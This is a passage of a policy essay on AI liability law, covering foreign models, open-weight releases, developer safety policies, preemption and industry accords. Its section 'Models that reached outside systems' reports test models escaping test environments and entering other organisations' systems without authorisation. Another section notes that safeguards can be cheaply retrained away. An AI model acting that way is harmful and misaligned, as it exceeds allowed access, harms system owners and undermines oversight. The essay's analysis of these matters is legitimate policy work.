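The provision most likely to get victims paid applies to American businesses that deploy foreign models. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the victim could recover from the deployer whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, but it would face the same difficulty collecting.

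Suppose a Chinese model costs an American business $3 million a year less than a domestic one, and either would cause $5 million a year of expected damages for which its developer was liable. The American developer would pay those damages itself, but under the rule the business would have to pay them if it used the Chinese model, which would leave it $2 million a year worse off. Foreign developers would therefore have a reason to make their models safer or accept the jurisdiction of American courts, to avoid losing customers. The rule would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded copy at home.

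BillTrack50 lists five sponsors for the bill and no action since September 2025, when Durbin introduced it and it was referred to the Judiciary Committee the same day. Hawley has since turned to a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy, which would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

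### Whether an American developer would leave

Moving abroad is a poor way to avoid damages. If a company moved from California to Singapore but kept selling to Americans, they could still sue it in American courts. To avoid paying, it would have to give up its American customers and put its assets beyond the reach of those courts. Rules about how companies train models are easier to avoid, because they often apply only where the training takes place.

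The industry's investments are also hard to move. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that five large American companies had committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out, including leases of up to 30 years (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). A developer can rent computers in another country, but it would struggle to replace that much capacity quickly, and American export rules restrict the advanced chips it could use in China. It would also have to persuade its researchers to emigrate and its investors to rely on foreign courts.

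A race makes moving more expensive because the delay lowers a company's expected winnings. The company in the example has an expected liability of $2 billion if it does not test. If moving took as long as testing, the delay would also cost the company $2 billion in expected winnings, so it would gain nothing by moving even if it escaped liability completely.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its work abroad because of liability. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI are a more likely reason than lawsuits. The lack of examples is only modest evidence that liability wouldn't cause developers to move, since no court has yet ordered an AI developer to pay a ruinous sum for an accident.

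### Losing ground to China

American developers could lose ground to Chinese ones even if no developer relocated. If fear of damages led an American company to spend three months on testing, a Chinese rival could use those months to catch up. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, so that delay might use up much of the lead. Chinese companies were already ahead in models that anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

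The lead would probably shrink by less than three months. Chinese developers learn from American models, so a later American release would also delay some of their work. Some of the precautions that liability encourages, such as a filter that checks requests, also cost money but need not delay the next model.

Losing ground to foreign rivals also affects safety differently from moving abroad. If an American developer moved abroad and escaped liability, it would build the same system with less care, and the public would lose the benefit of the rule. If it stayed and tested its system, that system would be safer, even though a Chinese company's untested system might come to matter more. Gan's model suggests that one careful developer is still worth having, but that is less reassuring to anyone whose main fear is that China will win the race.

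China's rules may limit how far its developers expand abroad. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers installing restricted models overseas but not serving foreigners through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

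These controls would make it harder for a Chinese developer to leave China, and an American developer thinking of moving there would have to consider whether it could later take its models out. The controls would also encourage Chinese companies to serve Americans from computers in China or to publish their weights. Either choice would leave an American court with little to seize.

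## Observation: open-weight releases and who can be sued for them

A Chinese developer that only publishes weights may be beyond the reach of an American court, but American and European companies publish weights too, and victims can sue them where they are based. Publishing could still lower the damages such a company expects to pay, because the law may treat a free release more leniently than a sale, victims may be unable to trace harm to the model, and later developers can argue that the dangerous capability was already public.

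### Strangers and licences

A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it by releasing the model, and caused the injury by doing so. To collect anything, the victim also needs a defendant who can pay.

In a negligence claim, the duty of care is usually the easiest element to establish, because a developer owes it to anyone it foreseeably endangers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a published model that leads a teenager to self-harm because its developer did not test it properly. The developer can be liable for negligence even if it earned nothing from the release.

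Courts exempt some ordinary businesses from liability for misuse of what they sell. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2024 for a much broader exemption, under which companies that build specific applications could be liable but the maker of the underlying model could not. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to excuse developers from all liability for misuse, and cites a 2008 Florida ruling that anyone holding anthrax must take care that nobody steals it and uses it to kill. A general-purpose model has ordinary uses but may also have dangerous capabilities, so a court would probably ask how dangerous the particular capability was. A developer that had tested for that capability could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable.

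Open models usually come with a licence that disclaims liability. People who download the model accept those terms, so the disclaimer may defeat their claims, although many courts won't enforce a disclaimer in cases of gross negligence. But the licence doesn't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to it, such as a hospital whose computers are disabled by an attacker using the model. American courts have let people sue careless manufacturers they have no contract with since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a driver recovered damages from Buick for a defective wheel although he had bought the car from a dealer.

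Some licences, including those for Meta's Llama models, also require users to reimburse the developer if a third party sues it. This protects the developer if the user is a large company, but not if the user is a hacker with no money. Licences that prohibit cyberattacks don't stop criminals, and a victim's lawyer could cite the prohibition as evidence that the developer foresaw the attack.

### The end of charitable immunity

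In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that developers who release a model for free still have to take reasonable care, even though they often present the release as a gift to the public. Choi traces the belief that open-source AI is exempt from liability to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected hospitals, schools and churches from lawsuits. American judges adopted it in the nineteenth century, partly because they feared that damages would use up money donated for good works. Most states abolished or restricted it in the twentieth century, as courts decided that injured people should not have to subsidise a charity by bearing their own losses. Choi accepts that open models can bring large public benefits, but denies that those benefits outweigh the usual reasons for requiring care.

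Even before its decline, charitable immunity would have given AI developers only partial protection. Many courts applied it only to claims by people the charity had helped, so a hospital might be immune from a suit by a patient but not from one by a passerby. The victim of a cyberattack is in the passerby's position, so the doctrine would not have blocked the victim's suit in those courts.

An earlier article by Choi compares donated software with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's generosity makes no difference to liability, but legislatures have created limited exceptions. One is a 1996 federal law that protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm deliberately. Congress could protect donated models similarly, but the case is weaker because spoiled food mostly harms the people who eat it, while an attacker can use a donated model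 against anyone. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes holding open models to the same standards as closed ones, except for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. That exception might cover a university but not a company that uses a free model to attract customers.

### When a release is careless

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, correct faults and cut off users. If it publishes the weights, it loses that control over downloaded copies and can't recall them. Anyone with modest technical skill can then retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, as researchers cheaply did with Meta's Llama 2 in an experiment cited by Ramakrishnan. People may also find ways to get better results from the model than its developer did. A careful developer would therefore test the model with its safeguards removed and allow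 for abilities that the tests missed.

In negligence cases, courts also consider a release's benefits. Open weights let outside researchers study how a model works internally, which they generally can't do through a website, and may reduce the power of a few large companies. A court could still ask whether the developer could have achieved much of this more safely, perhaps by giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

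These benefits are one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence to strict liability. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, although all it did was release a model that teaches well. Since the developer collects only part of the benefit its model brings to the public, making it pay for all the harm could discourage releases that are worthwhile overall.

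### Altered copies and missing logs

A developer doesn't escape liability just because somebody altered its model, since a court may find that the alteration was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which the developer should not have to pay. It supplies the weights to a university, which carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. That developer had no reason to distrust the university, whereas one that publishes its weights openly has good reason to distrust some of the people who download them. The open-weight developer would have a better defence if the person who altered the model had added a dangerous ability than if they had removed the safeguards on an existing one.

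When a model's weights are open, a victim may have more trouble proving which model the attacker used, since the developer has no logs from downloaded copies. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting incentive "perverse" because a developer can make itself harder to sue by choosing the riskier kind of release.

Suppose misuse of a hosted model would cause $100 million of harm a year, and victims could trace 60 percent of it to the model. If the developer published the weights instead, the harm would rise to $150 million a year, but victims could trace only 20 percent of it.

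| What the developer expects to pay each year | Hosting the model | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Under strict liability | $60 million | $30 million |
| Under negligence, if publishing was careless | $0 | $30 million |
| Under negligence, if publishing was reasonable | $0 | $0 |

The figures for negligence assume that the developer would host the model with reasonable safeguards. Under strict liability, the developer would save $30 million by publishing the model, but the public would suffer another $50 million of harm. Under negligence, it would save $30 million by hosting, provided that courts found publication negligent. Ramakrishnan makes the same argument without the numbers. If Weil is right that courts will check only whether a developer used established safety techniques, a developer that used them might owe nothing whether it hosted or published, and negligence law would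 not discourage it from publishing.

Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose, a federal appeals court said that when conduct is wrongful because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the conduct caused it. This could help a victim who knows which model the attacker used but can't show how much it contributed, though it would not help one who can't identify the model.

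### Is a free model a product?

American product liability law applies to companies in the business of selling or distributing products. Some of its rules let victims recover damages without proving carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer with no commercial motive for publishing weights would almost certainly fall outside this law, even if courts treated AI models as products. Negligence would then be the victim's main claim.

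If the developer gave the model away to help sell something else, the victim could reasonably argue that product liability applied, because the Restatement's section on commercial distributors includes businesses that provide products to promote some other commercial activity.

Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases too, but Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who put a defective model into a free app might then owe damages along with the developer, because product liability can reach everyone in the chain of distribution.

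The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes a similar distinction. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers software, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a research model would normally be exempt. A company isn't exempt just because it charges nothing, since supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

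If a manufacturer builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for the model's defects. The victim still has somebody to sue, but the original developer has less reason to prevent the defect. The Directive also stops companies from using contract terms to limit what an injured person can claim, so a licence disclaimer would not block claims under the Directive, even from users. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data. If an attacker wrecked a company's network, the company would have to rely on other law.

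### The case for open models

Supporters of open models stress what the public would lose if developers stopped publishing them. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect startups and researchers around the world to build on open tools because they are cheap and easy to modify. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a financial interest in AI startups. The digital rights group CDT (2024) warned the US Commerce Department that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values.

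*Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recommends that governments monitor the "marginal risks" of open models, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do by other means. It opposes making developers broadly liable for harm that others do with their models.

Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a release, and negligence law can take it into account. If a model gives criminals no more help than existing software and textbooks do, publishing it is unlikely to be careless. But this doesn't support a general exemption from liability, which would also protect a developer whose release added a great deal of risk. The benefits of openness are a better argument against strict liability than against negligence, because in a negligence case the court can weigh them when deciding whether the release was reasonable.

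### Three releases in late 2026

The French company Mistral previewed Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on October 6. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral would test the model for about three weeks with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Mistral published the weights in late October, after further training had improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores.

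Mistral says it publishes its models so that developers, businesses and institutions can own, customise and control their AI. It also reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests in its tests. That figure is for the model as published, and a retrained copy might refuse far fewer.

In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI introduced its new model on October 23 as an advance in "open intelligence" and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on November 5. Moonshot offered the model to customers before publishing the weights, and Mistral had offered an earlier version as a preview, so neither release was the immediate sharing of research that would slow the race in Gan's model.

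Amazon released Ergo and its weights on December 1. Amazon (2026) says customers wanted to control their AI by running it on their own hardware or customising it with their own data. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon also wanted to offer an American model that would let businesses protect their prompts and data. Amazon has optimised Ergo for its own chips and offers it through its cloud service, so giving away the weights could help it sell computing. That looks like a commercial motive under both the American and the European rules.

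No public evidence shows that fear of lawsuits drove any of these releases, though a company would be unlikely to disclose such a motive. The three companies' conduct is more informative. All of them also offer the models as online services, which brings them customers, revenue and records that make them easier to sue. A company whose main aim was to avoid damages would have published the weights and left the hosting to others.

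No court appears to have held a developer liable for harm that somebody did with published weights. The main chatbot cases that Ramakrishnan discusses, against OpenAI and Character Technologies, concern products that the companies ran themselves. The absence of judgments doesn't mean that publishers of weights are immune, because victims may have been unable to identify the model, or an open model may not yet have caused the kind of injury that leads to a major lawsuit.

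Amazon would be the best of the three to sue in an American court, because it has enormous assets in the country. Mistral is a much smaller company based in Paris, and collecting damages from Moonshot could be as difficult as collecting them from Taishan was. Liability would therefore put the most pressure on Amazon. If Amazon withdrew Ergo for fear of damages, its customers could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison. The threat of damages would have deterred Amazon but might not have made the public much safer.

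### Comparing a model with what is already public

Moonshot compared its model with rival open models when deciding how much hacking skill to leave in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that its release would not go beyond what freely available models could already do. The table shows the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

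| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's release scored almost 48 percentage points higher than its own previous model, but it did not raise the highest score available to the public, which DeepSeek's model had already set. DeepSeek's model is the more reasonable comparison, because an attacker would look for the best model available, and the comparison did lead Moonshot to leave out the hacking material. But if DeepSeek's model had solved 95 percent of the tasks, the same policy would have allowed Moonshot to include that material. One company's decision to publish a more dangerous model therefore relaxes the limit for every company that follows this policy.

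A developer that publishes later could cite the earlier release in court to argue that publishing was not careless, because it added little danger, and did not cause the harm, because the attacker would otherwise have used the earlier model. The causation argument is stronger here than when the alternative is a rival's hosted service, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

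The first company to publish a model with a dangerous capability can't argue that early attackers would otherwise have used a rival's model. It can at least make that argument about later attacks, once other companies have published equally capable models. The first publisher would therefore face the most liability, mostly for attacks that happen before others catch up. That could make companies reluctant to publish first, but would do much less to deter those that follow.

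Similar scores also don't prove that a second model adds nothing. DeepSeek's model failed 14.3 percent of the tasks, and Moonshot's may have solved some of those. An attacker with both models could solve anywhere from 85.7 to 100 percent, depending on how much their successes overlap. If the attack in a lawsuit required the second model, its developer could not argue that the first would have been enough.

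## Observation: what developers and lawmakers have done

Moonshot decided how much hacking skill to leave in its model based on what a rival had already released. American developers also cite their rivals when they explain how cautious they will be. Their statements, safety policies and lobbying give some idea of how much their decisions depend on what rivals do, and whether the threat of damages affects those decisions too.

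### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Elon Musk explained his decision to join the AI race by saying that AI is happening "whether I do it or not". Other executives have used the same reasoning to explain weakening a promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

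In April 2025, OpenAI added a version of the argument to its Preparedness Framework, which governs the safeguards it applies to dangerous models. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In a later post, OpenAI called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

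The check on overall risk is limited because OpenAI could compare the risk it adds with a total that a rival has already raised. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 percent to 5 percent, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 5.5 percent. OpenAI could call the extra half a percentage point small, although it equals half the original risk. If other companies reasoned the same way, their additions would accumulate.

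A court could find a developer negligent even if its safeguards matched a rival's. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care. A developer that publicly lowered its safeguards to match a competitor's would also have shown that it knew of better ones.

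In the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

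Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

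Anthropic thinks a lone pause could make the world less safe, which goes further than the usual claim that restraint achieves nothing. In Gan's model, one company's slowdown makes the public safer, but the model's three companies are equally careful. Anthropic's fear is more plausible if its systems are much safer than its rivals' or if its rivals depend on its safety research, though both are hard for outsiders to check.

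An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which competitors' conduct determines what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
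| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The list omits a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in that situation, where a promise to delay would hurt it most. The first two commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy links to AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of progress. In an amended share-sale filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met that threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

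Three weeks later, on November 30, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). The new pause is narrower than the 2023 promise, which covered development as well as deployment. Still, it is good evidence that a company can hold back unilaterally despite competition, even after declining to promise that it would.

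Anthropic's motives are harder to establish because nobody can observe the company without competitors, whereas Falk and Szech could compare people in groups with people who decided alone. Competition may have caused the February policy change, or it may have been an acceptable explanation for a decision with other causes. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the November pause, but so may security problems, concern for the company's reputation during a share sale, or a hope that rivals would follow.

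Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that rivals can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few had done so, the other companies became much more interested in that practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, and the effect is more plausible for practices that help with recruitment than for delays that give up a lead.

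### Signs of liability in filings, insurance and products

Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, lists risks to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. One risk is that Anthropic's models develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

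EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, and that more safety testing could affect its competitive position. Anthropic also warned about a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI, even if its own models were not responsible. Nuclear operators had a similar worry after Three Mile Island.

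Risk factors in company filings are weak evidence that liability changes conduct. Companies disclose risks partly because shareholders can sue over misleading omissions, and a warning can protect a company from those suits without making its models safer. The warning could have some effect in a later tort case, though, because a developer that had described a danger to investors would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

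A leading developer may be able to pay for a large accident and still have reason to risk one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Damages of $50 billion would be 2.5 percent of $2 trillion. In the example, the company would skip its tests for any prize above $20 billion, which is 1 percent of that valuation.

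Insurers have reacted to the threat of lawsuits more visibly than developers have. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business without cover may buy less AI, or demand that the developer promise to pay for accidents. An uninsured developer still has a reason to be careful if it is rich enough to bear its own losses, but a poor developer loses the scrutiny of an insurer that might have inspected it.

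The clearest product changes followed lawsuits over chatbots and young people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. Within about a week the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT, and introduced them the next month. Character Technologies, which faced several similar suits, announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

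The timing suggests that lawsuits contributed to these changes, although both companies also faced bad publicity, new legislation and questions from the Federal Trade Commission. Parental controls also require little sacrifice in a race, because a company can add them without delaying its next model. Character Technologies sacrificed more by giving up some users. Neither change shows that a developer would postpone a frontier release for fear of damages.

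Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No public change to ChatGPT can yet be traced to the October suits. Any such change would be hard to attribute to tort liability, because states can seek penalties and court orders unavailable to private victims.

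### Models that reached outside systems

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached computers they were not supposed to access. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack a federal education website. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as AI improves.

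A developer sued over one of these intrusions would gain little by arguing that rivals would have built such a model anyway. A competitor's model might have behaved as badly in a test, but it did not enter the same system. No criminal or customer came between the developer and the victim, and the developer's logs should show what the model did. There may also be evidence of carelessness. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

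Yet no owner of an affected system appears to have sued for damages. The losses may have been too small, since the owner of a database that an intruder only reads may lose little more than the cost of an investigation. American negligence law also often denies compensation for purely financial losses. The main federal law against hacking lets victims sue, but they usually have to show at least $5,000 of losses and an intentional intrusion, and it bars suits over negligently designed software. Some victims may have settled privately, and others may not have known that a model had entered their systems.

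A court can't make a developer pay for a near miss unless someone sues. Suppose an intrusion cost its victim $20,000 and had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would owe an extra $10 million in punitive damages. But someone would first have to sue over the $20,000, and a court would have to accept an estimate of such a small probability.

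OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused during a close race, without a judgment against it. Fear of damages could have contributed, but fear of regulators or of losing control of the model would explain the decision at least as well.

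### What would happen to tort claims

Lawmakers can weaken the deterrent by limiting what victims may claim. The first major dispute over a frontier AI law did not lead to such limits. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, which left existing tort claims unchanged. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". He did not cite competition with China. OpenAI had come closer to that argument when it opposed the bill in a letter, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California and calling for federal rules to protect America's lead in AI.

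In Illinois, a 2026 bill, SB 3444, would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill would help avoid a patchwork of state rules and preserve American leadership in innovation. The leadership argument concerns competition with other countries in general, not only China.

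The bill would remove liability for ordinary negligence at roughly the scale of disaster where Tsalidis's model bill would impose strict liability. In the $50 billion example, unless a court might call skipping the test reckless, a developer that had published the required reports would save nothing by testing and would skip the test even if it had no competitors. Ordinary tort law would still apply to smaller accidents, so a developer could owe more for an accident that did $900 million of damage than for one that did $50 billion.

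Federal preemption could affect claims in every state. In its legislative framework of March 2026, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI laws and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress treated damages as a penalty, the victims of the water-system attack might lose their claim before any court considered whether the attacker could have used a rival's model. The administration's stated reasons included international competition. The executive order that called for the framework described the United States as "in a race with adversaries" for supremacy in AI.

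The effect of such a law on tort claims would depend on its exact wording. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over an engine with no propeller guard to continue, even though a federal boating statute overrode certain state laws and regulations. In 2008 it held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices barred a lawsuit over a catheter that federal regulators had approved. An AI law could therefore abolish many tort claims without mentioning them, but a clause that expressly preserved such claims would protect most of them.

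One of the administration's advisers has cited tort law as a reason not to regulate. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks told AI companies to "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. That position makes sense only if victims can still bring product liability claims, nearly all of which arise under state law.

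Senators were meanwhile discussing a federal duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The stated purpose was safety, not competition with China. A duty that only the secretary could enforce would not by itself entitle a victim to damages. But if state claims survived, a victim could use a breach of the duty as evidence of negligence. Congress could instead make compliance a complete defence, and a developer that satisfied the secretary would then face little risk of a jury awarding damages.

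Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it risked causing $1 billion of damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers, and that developers could pay the evaluators if this did not affect their independence. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies" in a statement that did not cite China.

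The draft would also have displaced much state law. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. If the displaced law included tort claims, the government could not block a model that threatened $500 million of damage, and the victims might not be able to sue afterwards. If it did not, the evaluators' reports could help victims prove what a developer had known.

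OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill suggests that it would like less liability for catastrophes, as almost any defendant would. But a company's position on these bills is not a reliable measure of how much it fears damages, and OpenAI's support does not show whether the present level of liability makes it more careful.

### Rules for every rival at once

If competition prevents restraint, the obvious remedy is a rule that applies to all the competitors. The closest thing to such a rule in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire independent auditors and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the whole system.

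The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

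The accord could affect liability even though it would not slow the race in Gan's model. If a signatory skipped the promised audit and its AI system then hurt someone, the victim could argue that six competitors had publicly agreed that a reasonable developer would have had one. An ignored warning from an auditor would be even stronger evidence. A company that kept its promises would have a better defence, but following the industry's practice would not guarantee that it won, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows.

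Amodei's November plan goes further and proposes legislation covering five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. Under one such limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

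A mandatory wait would make liability more effective. If every competitor had to wait long enough to run the tests in the earlier example, none would fall behind by running them, and the threat of damages would be enough to make each company test. Foreign developers outside the law could still make progress during the wait. Amodei's answer is to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, which are meant to preserve America's lead.

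Developers that tried to arrange a slowdown without legislation could face antitrust liability. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

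The subscribers have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to support a claim. Public endorsements of a rival's proposal may be closer to an agreement than silent imitation, but executives can support a policy without promising each other anything. The subscribers would then have to show that they lost money because better models were delayed.

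If an antitrust suit over a joint slowdown succeeded, the developers would owe more relative to the harm than a careless developer usually owes under tort law. A developer whose carelessness causes $1 billion of harm ordinarily owes $1 billion, but competitors whose illegal agreement costs their customers $1 billion owe $3 billion, because federal law triples antitrust damages. The customers can collect the whole sum from any one of the competitors, and under a 1981 Supreme Court ruling, that company cannot make the others contribute.

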